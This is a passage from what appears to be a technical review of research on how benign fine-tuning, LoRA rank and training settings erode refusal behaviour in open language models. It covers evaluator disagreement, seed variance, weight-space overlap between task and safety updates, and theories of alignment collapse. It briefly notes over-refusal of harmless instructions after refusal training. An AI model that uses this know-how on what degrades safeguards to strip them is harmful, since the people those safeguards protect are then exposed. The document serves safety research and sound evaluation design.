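| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes-or-no reading | 42.1 → 87.3 | 9.4 → 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple-choice science | 78.2 → 86.9 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Multiple-choice science | 86.4 → 91.0 | 6.8 → 35.8 |

In the first four rows, the models gained 23 to 54 points of accuracy, while the share of flagged answers changed by less than 2 points in either direction. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the test's answer format. Still, this is better evidence for the incidental explanation than the conversation scores, because the models clearly learned something. But maths problems mostly left refusal intact in other studies, so these tasks may simply be a kind that does little damage to it.

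Harmful answers rose until the second pass over the training data and generally declined after it, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why. If the pattern is common, a developer who stops after one pass to save money may get a model that is worse at its task and less safe.

But this pattern doesn't always hold. Fraser and colleagues trained for five passes at a tenth of the learning rate and found that harmful answers kept rising or stayed at their raised level. Kim and colleagues found that longer training at a moderate learning rate reduced the rate of harmful answers from 15.6% to 8.6%, but at a high learning rate it stayed high. The effect of training length seems to depend on the other settings.

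The main results average over the two ranks, but separate results wouldn't have settled the effect of rank either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and set α equal to the rank. Under the rule Chen and colleagues derived, the learning rate at rank 64 should then have been half the rate at rank 16, so the larger adapters were in effect trained more aggressively.

### One-word answers and disagreeing evaluators

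Most of the increase in the last two rows of the table is probably an error, because Llama Guard flagged many of the single-letter replies that multiple-choice training had produced. It also flagged the reply "FALSE", which a Llama model trained on yes-or-no questions gave to a request for help destroying evidence of a killing, even though that reply offers no useful help.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked whether incoherent answers were more likely to be flagged. They used GPT-2, an old language model, to measure the answers' perplexity, which tends to be high for incoherent text. In Qwen3-4B, the share of flagged answers rose with perplexity. They recommend always reporting perplexity next to safety scores. They also suggest rewriting harmful test questions in the format that the model was trained to answer, since a model that answers only with letters could still choose harmful options.

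Even for coherent answers, the result depends on whether the evaluator measures refusal or harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the models' answers after Alpaca training, using Llama Guard for harm and a second evaluator for compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because some answers respond to the request without saying anything dangerous. In the smallest Llama, the number of answers flagged as harmful could fall over the five passes while compliance rose.

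In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, and a fine-tuned Llama model produced a dull sentence about the economy. The compliance evaluator counted the response as fulfilling the request, but a separate tool rated its toxicity at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Refusal scorers and safety classifiers often disagree. Lee and colleagues compared a refusal scorer with Llama Guard on 91,090 answers, and their labels differed on 9,653, or about 11%. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no standard refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Treating every non-refusal as harmful would have added almost 10 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful answers. The keyword list that Kim and colleagues used can instead undercount harmful answers, because it counts an answer as safe if it contains a word such as "illegal", even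 if the rest of the answer helps with the request. However, the average harmfulness grade from their judge model fell along with the keyword results.

The measured damage also depends on which harmful requests are used in the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that maths training made Llama-3.1-8B look safer than the original model on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another.

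Evaluator error doesn't explain away the damage from benign fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues labeled incoherent text separately and still found that refusal weakened in most of their models. Their two judge models agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a LoRA model's answer complied. Training settings could explain more of the damage. All the LoRA runs in that study used batches of 8 and a fairly high learning rate, the sort of settings that Kim and colleagues would expect to do harm. But the same settings mostly left refusal intact when the training data was maths, so they can't be the whole cause.

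### Chance

Fraser and colleagues repeated every training run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. A Llama model trained on Dolly for four passes answered 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, although the two runs shared every setting that a paper would normally report.

Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral models showed no clear difference. Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same model at 0.7, and they varied more after fine-tuning.

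*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that answers to the same request switched between refusing and complying for 19.4% of requests at a temperature of 1 and 7.8% at a temperature of 0. Asking each question only once misclassified 7.6% of them. These errors partly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of requests, so they matter less for an overall rate than for deciding whether a model is safe on a particular topic.

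Fine-tuned models may be unusually inconsistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested how often models contradict themselves when asked the same question several times. Frontier models rarely did, but models fine-tuned on narrow data often did, so a single answer from such a model is weak evidence of what it will usually do.

Fine-tuning still increased harmful answers substantially in every open model that Fraser and colleagues trained on the original data, whatever the seed. Chance can't explain an increase that large, but it could explain the much smaller differences between adapters.

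### How two ranks can differ by accident

Suppose that rank has no effect on refusal, and that harmful answers depend only on how much a model has learned. In this invented example, 4% of answers are harmful at 60% task accuracy and 14% at 70%. An experimenter trains a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter for 500 steps each, with the same learning rate and α equal to the rank. The rank-64 adapter takes larger steps and reaches 70% accuracy, while the rank-8 adapter reaches only 60%, so the higher rank seems to raise the harmful-response rate by 10 percentage points. With a better learning rate or more steps, the rank-8 adapter would also have reached 70% accuracy and given 14% harmful answers.

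If harm rises and then falls during a run, undertraining can also have the opposite effect and make the lower rank look more dangerous.

Evaluator error works differently. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, u the share of these that the evaluator misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

h(1 − u) + (1 − h)f

If u and f are the same for both models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (1 − u − f). Equal errors therefore make a real gap look smaller, but they can't create one. A false gap appears only if the evaluator makes more mistakes on one model than on the other, which incoherent answers can cause.

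Suppose a rank-8 model and a rank-64 model each give 30 truly harmful answers to 500 requests, and the evaluator catches them all. The rank-8 model also gives 10 meaningless one-word replies, while the rank-64 model gives 60 because it has fitted the format of the training answers more closely. If the evaluator flags half of these one-word replies as harmful, it counts 35 harmful answers for rank 8 and 60 for rank 64. The measured rates are then 7% and 12%, although the true rate is 6% for both models.

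These false gaps of 5 and 10 points are about as large as the gap between ranks in the PATCHER experiments for the model without a special defense.

### What a fair test needs

An experimenter should tune the learning rate at each rank using only task performance, because also tuning on the harm score would favor whichever rank got more attempts. The task should have checkable answers and be one the original model does badly, and the training answers should be long enough that the model keeps writing normal text.

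The easiest way to compare adapters at equal task score is to save several checkpoints during each run and plot harmful answers against task score for each rank. If the curves coincide, rank has no effect on harmful answers beyond its effect on how much the model learns. Comparing whole curves is safer than comparing at a single score, because harm can rise and fall within a run. If a small adapter never reaches the higher scores, the comparison can only cover the scores it does reach.

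The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a true difference δ between two groups takes about 16σ²/δ² runs per group, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Cao and colleagues found that three seeds of the same setup typically spanned 5 points, which suggests a σ of about 3. Detecting a 5-point effect of rank would then take about six seeds per rank, and a 2-point effect about 36. These estimates are probably low, because setups that weaken refusal are likely to vary more. No published comparison of ranks and refusal comes near 36 seeds per rank, so an effect as small as 2 points could easily exist undetected.

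One evaluator should check the answers for refusal and another for harm, and a person should read a sample of the cases where they disagree. Incoherent answers should be counted separately, because leaving them out would hide that one rank breaks the model more often, and counting them as harmful would repeat the error with the single letters. The test should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

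Two studies have already carried out parts of this design. Cao and colleagues met several of the measurement conditions but used only one rank and one LoRA learning rate. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate at every rank but didn't measure refusal. Training six ranks with six seeds each would take 36 runs, and finding the learning rates would take perhaps 30 more. The total is about half the number of models Cao and colleagues trained. The runs would have to be longer than the 200 steps they used, to give the smaller adapters time to run out of capacity.

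## Do task learning and refusal use the same directions in the weights?

Task training and training that affects refusal change some of the same directions in the weights, but nobody has shown that this overlap is what weakens refusal. A larger adapter can use its extra rank for the task without disturbing refusal if the two use separate directions, but if they share directions, an adapter that learns more of the task will also tend to disturb refusal more, as the intrinsic explanation predicts.

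Two 2025 papers seem to give opposite answers, but they compared different kinds of training and looked at different sides of the weight matrices.

### The weights that refusal depends on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a chat model that are needed for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. They studied the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models, which are now long outdated. For each weight, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's predictions on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions. Weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions made up less than 3% of the total. A similar analysis of each weight matrix identified fewer than 100 such directions out of 4,096, or about 2.5%.

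With these safety-critical weights removed, the smaller model refused almost no harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests was 58% before the removal and stayed above 50% afterward.

The separation was only partial, though. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also needed, accuracy on those tasks fell to about 35%. Removing only the most important direction lowered it to 38%. This overlap makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. The overlap was smaller in the MLP than in the attention matrices, which might favor MLP adapters, but they didn't test whether training there does less damage.

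Freezing the safety-critical weights didn't protect refusal for long. After training on ten harmless Alpaca examples, the model failed to refuse 23% of harmful requests with two-thirds of all its weights frozen, compared with 53% with none frozen. After 100 examples, the rates were 89% and 94%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Lee and colleagues later found a similar effect, in which damage moves to unfrozen layers. A developer therefore can't predict which changes would disrupt refusal just from knowing which weights it uses now.

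### Measuring the overlap between updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared whole training updates instead of individual weights. They used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5 in its 1.5B, 3B and 7B sizes. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's to get an "alignment update". They also trained the base models only on answers labeled safe to get a separate "safety update".

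They then fully fine-tuned the chat models and the safety-trained models for one pass on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. This gave them a useful update and a harmful update to compare with the others.

To compare two updates V and W, they broke each into its singular directions and kept the strongest ones, enough to account for a chosen share of the update's squared size. If the columns of Q_V and Q_W are the directions kept, the overlap is

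MSO = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

where k_V and k_W are the numbers of directions kept and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. MSO stands for mode subspace overlap. It is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger one. Random sets have an expected overlap of max(k_V, k_W)/d, where d is the length of each direction. Two random sets of 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 2.4%.

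All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. In the chat models, the largest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates, and in the safety-trained models it was between the useful and safety updates. If refusal had its own directions, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because they change refusal in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the shared directions as a general learning subspace, meaning a set of directions in which changes strongly affect behavior whatever the training is for. They found the same pattern after training the smallest Llama model for safety with a preference-based method.

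The pattern could have other causes. The useful and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same brief fine-tuning procedure, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer chat training. This difference alone could make the first two more alike. The safety-trained models also weren't very safe. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B scored 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official chat model, so its safety update may have little to do with refusal.

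Ponkshe and colleagues used maths as the useful task, but Cao and colleagues found that maths training mostly leaves refusal intact. If a maths update overlaps heavily with a harmful one and the model still refuses harmful requests, overlap is a poor predictor of lost refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues measured harmfulness after harmful and mixed training, but not after training on maths alone.

### Keeping or removing the shared directions

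Ponkshe and colleagues also tested what the alignment directions do. They kept only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay in the strongest half of the alignment update's directions, then repeated this with a random half. Both halves retained about the same share of the update's squared size. Each table cell gives the result before fine-tuning, with the random half, with the strongest half and with the full update.

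| Model | Maths accuracy after maths training (%) | Harmfulness after harmful training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13, 23, 25, 36 | 2.80, 3.37, 3.51, 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20, 25, 26, 30 | 1.74, 2.09, 2.61, 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47, 53, 55, 61 | 1.55, 1.78, 1.92, 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61, 64, 65, 72 | 1.47, 1.62, 1.81, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74, 74, 76, 81 | 1.30, 1.53, 1.66, 2.12 |

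In every model, the strongest half increased both maths accuracy and harmfulness more than the random half did. That supports the idea of general learning directions, but the advantage was larger for harm than for maths in four of the five models. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest half produced 52% of the full increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half, while the figures for maths were 60% and 50%. The alignment directions may therefore be somewhat specific to safety, which would fit the partial separation that Wei and colleagues found. This is weak evidence, because the differences in maths accuracy are only a point or two.

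In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Compared with removing random directions, this lowered maths accuracy faster and harmfulness at a similar rate. A filter based on the alignment directions therefore doesn't remove harm selectively. When they filtered one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, no layer they tried cleanly separated maths accuracy from harmfulness.

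### Refusal adapters and the original weights

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* tests whether training a model to refuse affects its other abilities. The researchers trained adapters on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 24.6% to 0.2%. Maths accuracy barely changed (45.8% to 45.6%), and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 53.5%.

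Full fine-tuning on the same data also stopped the jailbreaks, but maths accuracy fell to 32.6% and the knowledge score to 9.3%. Excessive caution probably caused some of this loss, because the researchers noticed that these models often refused harmless instructions.

To explain the difference, they compared each update ΔW with the original weight matrix W₀. They took the eight strongest input directions of each, meaning the patterns in a layer's input to which the matrix responds most, and calculated

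similarity = largest entry of V_ΔᵀV₀

where the columns of V_Δ and V₀ are those directions, so the entries are cosines. Even in the matrices where it was highest, the similarity was typically below 0.1 for refusal adapters and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Adapters trained on finance and code were more similar to the original weights than the refusal adapter was, and they lowered general performance more.

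A cosine below 0.1 is close to what random directions would give. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, but the study reports the highest of 64 cosines in each matrix and shows only the five most similar matrices. By a rough calculation, chance alone would then produce values of about 0.06. LoRA's input directions, set by its matrix A, also start out random and may not move far during training. The low similarity could therefore come from LoRA's form as much as from anything about refusal. LoRA's form is probably not the whole explanation, because the finance and code adapters had the same form and still overlapped more.

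Being perpendicular to eight directions is also a weak condition, because the original matrix responds to thousands of input directions and any adapter must use some of them.

The model's activations give more direct evidence. Refusal adapters changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but they shifted the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. The adapters thus acted mainly on the prompts they were meant to affect, which is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without much effect on its ordinary work. A firm fine-tuning a chat model needs to know the reverse, whether the model can learn its ordinary work without much effect on refusal, and this result doesn't show that.

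### Why both results can hold

The two papers differ in nearly every part of the comparison:

| | Ponkshe and colleagues | *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* |
|---|---|---|
| Directions compared | Updates from several kinds of training, with each other | Updates from refusal training, with the original weights |
| Type of training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA and full fine-tuning |
| Side of the matrix | Output directions | Input directions |
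| Measure | Average squared overlap | Largest single cosine |
| Main finding | Useful and harmful updates overlap well above chance | Refusal adapters overlap very little |

A maths update and a harmful update can share directions with each other even if a refusal adapter shares few with the original weights. The second paper also found substantial overlap under full fine-tuning, the only kind of training the first paper used. The results could conflict only if they came from the same pairs of updates, measured in the same way.

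The difference between input and output directions matters because two adapters can write to the same output direction while responding to completely different prompts.

### A two-dimensional example

In a hypothetical layer with two inputs and two outputs, a rank-1 update, written as before, changes the output for an input x by (a·x)b. A task adapter has a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 0). A second adapter, which weakens refusal, has a = (0, 1) and the same b. A maths prompt gives the layer the input (1, 0), and a harmful prompt gives it (0, 1).

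The two adapters have the same output direction, so their overlap is 1 by the measure Ponkshe and colleagues used. Their input directions are perpendicular, so their input overlap is 0. The task adapter changes the output by (1, 0) on the maths prompt and does not change it on the harmful prompt. Learning the task therefore does not affect refusal, even though the output directions overlap completely.

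Now suppose the harmful prompt has something in common with the maths prompt, and its input to the layer is (0.6, 0.8). The adapters' input directions are still perpendicular, but the task adapter now changes the output on the harmful prompt by (0.6, 0). So low overlap between input directions doesn't guarantee that the task adapter will leave refusal intact.

The task adapter can avoid this by ignoring the part of its input direction that the harmful prompt uses:

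a′ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Replacing a with a′ makes the change on the harmful prompt 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. The change on the maths prompt falls to 0.64 of its original size, and multiplying a′ by 1/0.64 restores it. The final adapter is 25% larger than the original and has the same effect on the maths prompt, but it has no effect on the harmful prompt.

The adapter has to be larger when the two prompts are more similar. If θ is the angle between the two inputs, it has to be 1/sin θ times as large as it would be for perpendicular inputs. This factor is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 at a cosine of 0.99, and an update that large could have unwanted effects on other prompts. If the two inputs point in exactly the same direction, no adapter on this layer can change one output and not the other.

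*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a defense based on this idea. The method collects the inputs to each MLP's output matrix on harmful prompts, finds the directions in which those inputs hardly vary, and confines fine-tuning to those directions. The matrix's outputs for harmful prompts then stay almost the same, if training in earlier layers doesn't change its inputs. The method doesn't try to separate the task's output directions from those of refusal, and the example shows why this may be unnecessary.

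### What gradients add

The overlap measure also ignores sign. An update and its exact reverse have the same singular directions, so a maths update that strengthened refusal could get the same overlap score as one that weakened it. Gradients do have a sign, because they show whether each weight should increase or decrease to reduce the loss on some data.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that safety gradients lie in a few directions and task gradients in many more. The two were often negatively correlated, so a step that helped with the task also tended to weaken safety. They report that removing the conflicting part of each step preserved both task performance and nearly all of the original safety. If this holds widely, only a small part of what the task needs conflicts with safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment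 via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports a similar pattern in activations, where the cosine between reasoning and safety directions was consistently negative but averaged only about 0.13 in magnitude.

Some of the same researchers also worked on *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which found that the 20 strongest directions of the safety gradient held 86% to 95% of its squared size in four chat models. The gradient from a single general refusal had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient over a larger set. This fits Labunets's finding that uniform refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction. Because the safety gradient is so concentrated, a task could use many other directions, but the study didn't compare safety gradients with task gradients.

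Conflict between gradients also does not fully explain the damage. In one test in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a model with extra refusal training had a harmful-response rate of 70.6% after fine-tuning on the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, compared with 63.4% after fine-tuning on random harmless examples.

The researchers suggest that refusal is unusually sensitive to small weight changes. They measured how sharply the probability of a correct answer changes with the weights, both for refusals and for answers to science questions. The most sensitive direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the greatest sensitivity in the last layer's down projection rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. A task update might therefore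 disturb refusal even if it overlaps only slightly with the sensitive directions, particularly if training gradually drifts into them.

### The measurement that would decide

No one seems to have directly replicated or rebutted either 2025 paper. Several newer methods rest on the assumption that some separation is possible. *LSSF* (2026) treats a fine-tuning update as the sum of a task part, a redundant part and a part that works against safety, and adds a low-rank correction to cancel the last. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) keeps safety training out of the main directions that general abilities use. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accounts more fully for the entanglement finding by trying to rewrite the weights so that the parts critical to safety become separate from those that adapt to a task.

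More overlap scores wouldn't settle the dispute. A better test would divide a trained adapter's update according to its effect on harmful prompts:

ΔW = ΔWΠ + ΔW(I − Π)

Here Π keeps the input directions that harmful prompts hardly use, and I is the identity matrix. An experimenter would apply only ΔWΠ to the model and measure task performance and the harmful-response rate. As a control, they would remove a random part of the update of the same size.

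If the model kept both its task performance and its refusals, the directions that damage refusal would be unnecessary for the task, and the orthogonal reading would be right for developers' purposes. The entangled reading would be right if restoring refusal always reduced task performance as much as the random control did. A result in between seems most likely, given the partial separation in Llama-2. One failed attempt wouldn't prove entanglement, because training with the restriction from the start might preserve both task performance and refusals even if removing directions from a finished adapter doesn't.

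The test would need training data such as Alpaca or Dolly, because fine-tuning on maths may damage refusal too little to study. Repeating the test at several ranks would also show how adapter capacity affects the result. If larger adapters put a growing share of their update into ΔW(I − Π) without learning the task any better, the extra rank would be disturbing refusal for no benefit.

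## Do the theories show that the trade-off is unavoidable?

None of the current theories shows that an adapter must lose refusal to learn a task. Showing this would require a lower bound on the lost refusal that holds for every way of training the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound, but it covers only the early part of one kind of training, and its proof has a gap. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, whose rank-1 adapters taught reasoning models to refuse, also analyzed a linear model in which surplus rank erases an earlier skill. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives only upper bounds, which limit how bad the trade-off can get but can't show that one must exist.

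### How a harmless update could drift toward refusal

If refusal depends on only a few directions in the weights, most updates should barely move the weights along them. Springer and colleagues calculate that when an update's direction is random, d sensitive directions in a model with n weights receive on average d/n of its squared length. With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one millionth. Fine-tuning on harmless data damages refusal far more than this suggests, so they looked for something that steers the update toward the sensitive directions.

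They measure a skill by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. For refusal, these would be refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the original model, with weights θ*, already gives every answer its ideal probability, so any change counts as a loss. (An appendix weakens this assumption.) For a small weight change Δθ, the loss is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher matrix. To build it, one takes the gradient of an answer's log-probability, multiplies this vector by its own transpose, and averages over requests and answers. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in the weights, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the model's answers change along that direction. Moving 0.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 100 costs ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while the same move at eigenvalue 0.01 costs 0.00005. The sensitive subspace contains every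 combination of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

This subspace can be large even if refusal depends on a single direction in the activations. Springer and colleagues prove that if a skill involves only k dimensions of a layer's output, the Fisher matrix for a square weight matrix has rank at most k times the layer's width. For one dimension and a width of 4,096, up to 4,096 of the weight matrix's 16.8 million directions can be sensitive.

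Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start of training, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P the projection onto the sensitive subspace. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so training starts out nearly perpendicular to the sensitive subspace.
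- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, with γ above zero. Hg measures how the gradient turns as the model moves along it, so the training path bends into the sensitive subspace.

Springer and colleagues treat training as a continuous path that always runs directly downhill on the fine-tuning loss. After a time t, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

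The −tg term barely enters the sensitive subspace, because of the initial orthogonality. The Hg term enters it with a strength, weighted by F^½, of at least ½γt². The drift therefore grows as t². The loss is half the square of the weighted drift, so it should be at least about

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 2⁴ = 16. (The paper's headline formula has an extra factor λ, which the proof doesn't produce because γ already includes the curvature.)

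If the gradient pointed into the sensitive subspace from the start, the drift would grow as t and the loss as t². Doubling the time would then only quadruple the loss, but the damage would begin immediately. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that task and safety gradients often conflict, so this simpler case may apply to many real tasks.

### Where "inevitable" breaks down

The three conditions aren't enough to guarantee a loss of safety, although Springer and colleagues call the loss "structurally inevitable" when the conditions hold. The formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ leaves out terms that can be as large as t³, and the proof subtracts these from the t⁴ bound. At small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the resulting lower bound on the loss can be negative, which makes it uninformative.

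A model with two weights, x and y, shows that the gap matters. Suppose its refusal loss is ½(y − x²)² and training follows the path x = t, y = t². At the start, the loss is sensitive only to y, training moves only along x, and the path bends toward y with γ = 2. All three conditions hold, and the formula predicts a loss of at least t⁴/2. The actual loss stays at zero because the path follows the curve y = x², where refusal is preserved. If the refusal loss were ½y² instead, the same path would produce a loss of exactly t⁴/2. The instability condition has the same values in both cases because it uses the shape of the refusal loss only at the starting point.

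The sensitive subspace can also rotate during training. The paper's main text treats this as a small correction, but an appendix subtracts a term ρt² from the drift, so the coupling has to be stronger than the rotation. The appendix states this condition as γ > ρ, but its own inequality requires γ > 2ρ. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ in any language model because calculating the second derivatives takes too much computation, so nobody knows which real tasks meet the curvature condition.

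Where the quartic law holds, it describes early training, when the task loss falls in proportion to t and the refusal loss grows as t⁴. Halving the training time would then give up about half of the task improvement but cut the refusal loss to a sixteenth. This calculation treats the lower bound as the actual loss, which could be higher. If the actual loss did follow a law of this shape, stopping early could let a model learn a good deal of the task while losing little of its refusal behavior.

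The law also covers only training that follows the task's gradient without correction. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that a defense could keep updating its projection as the sensitive subspace moves, and they recommend methods that take curvature into account. Their argument is a good reason to distrust defenses that identify the sensitive directions only once, before training, but it doesn't rule out better ones. They also model training as continuous, so the learning rate changes only how fast the model moves along its path. The theory therefore can't explain why Kim, Kwak and colleagues preserved more refusal with gentler settings.

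### Tests on two small models

To check for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues calculated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. For every type of weight matrix, F had a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, which explains some of this concentration but not the steep drop among the largest eigenvalues.

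*When Safety Routing Breaks* found that sensitivity is more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The difference is less pronounced for the five most sensitive directions in each matrix, which account for 66% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 52% for science questions, than for the single most sensitive direction. Concentration alone is therefore unlikely to explain why refusal is so fragile.

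The same study gives a reason to doubt that the starting curvature controls the damage. Extra refusal training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the flatter model still answered 59.6% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% for the model without the extra training. If the starting curvature were the main factor, the difference should have been much larger.

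Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, using full fine-tuning and rank-64 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. A judge model graded the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
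| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| School maths, 100 examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen as risky | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

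Two results contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. The Llama adapters trained on summaries and on maths scored 1.10, slightly below the original model. These adapters may have learned little, because they were trained at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, which is usually too low for LoRA. The study doesn't report task performance, so it's unclear how much they learned.

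To test whether geometry predicts harm, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. They compressed each matrix's weight change to a vector v with the same random projection and computed vᵀFv, which is twice the loss that the quadratic formula predicts. Under full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the explicitly harmful examples generally produced higher scores than the ordinary tasks. The scores for the risky Alpaca examples didn't clearly stand out, even though training on those examples raised the Llama model's harmfulness to 3.70.

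For LoRA, the overlap score did not track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that LoRA's constrained form strengthens the curvature coupling. They say this result supports a "theoretical result on parametrization dependence", but none of the paper's theorems deals with the form of the update. The experiments can't show the effect of rank either, because every adapter had rank 64.

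The score measures the total overlap between an update and the sensitive subspace, so it can't show whether the training path pointed into the subspace from the start or curved into it later. Its success under full fine-tuning is therefore evidence for sensitive directions, but not for curvature coupling. The paper also proposes forecasting harm from the training data alone, which the score can't do because it requires the finished weight change.

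Extending the theory to LoRA would change the condition on initial orthogonality. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix and the adapter BA starts with B at zero, its first step moves the matrix along GAᵀA instead of G. GAᵀA usually isn't perpendicular to the sensitive directions, even when G is. With a random A, the relative deviation from G shrinks as the rank rises, so a larger adapter would be safer if this were the only effect.

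Experiments with longer training suggest that the early phase can be very short. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B took about 25 steps on 100 Alpaca examples and about 1,250 steps on 5,000. Training for fifty times as many steps would multiply a quartic bound by more than six million, but the harmful-response rate was 75.4% after the shorter run and 71.2% after the longer one. The model had evidently left the early phase within 25 steps. These runs also damaged much more than refusal, since accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 69% to 55% after the shorter run and to 28% after the longer one.

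The original model's rate of harmful answers was 6.2%. With rank-32 adapters, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, while the general knowledge score stayed at 65% or above. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 7.3% before fine-tuning, 4.5% after 100 examples and 9.1% after 5,000. These rates can't test the exponent because they count harmful answers instead of measuring log-probabilities, but they show that refusal can survive a short LoRA run and erode in a longer one.

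### Surplus rank in a linear model

Unlike the curvature theory, the one that Xue and Mirzasoleiman propose includes rank explicitly. Their model is a single matrix W that multiplies an input to produce an output. It has already learned an old task perfectly and now trains on a new one. Each task has a target matrix Θ. Its inputs contain a signal of strength s in some directions and noise of strength ν in all the others, and the correct output depends only on the signal. The loss on a task is

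s²‖signal part of (W − Θ)‖² + ν²‖noise part of W‖²

The model's loss comes from responding wrongly to the signal and from responding at all to the noise. Xue and Mirzasoleiman scale both tasks so that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of C. A loss of C on the old task therefore means the model has lost the skill completely.

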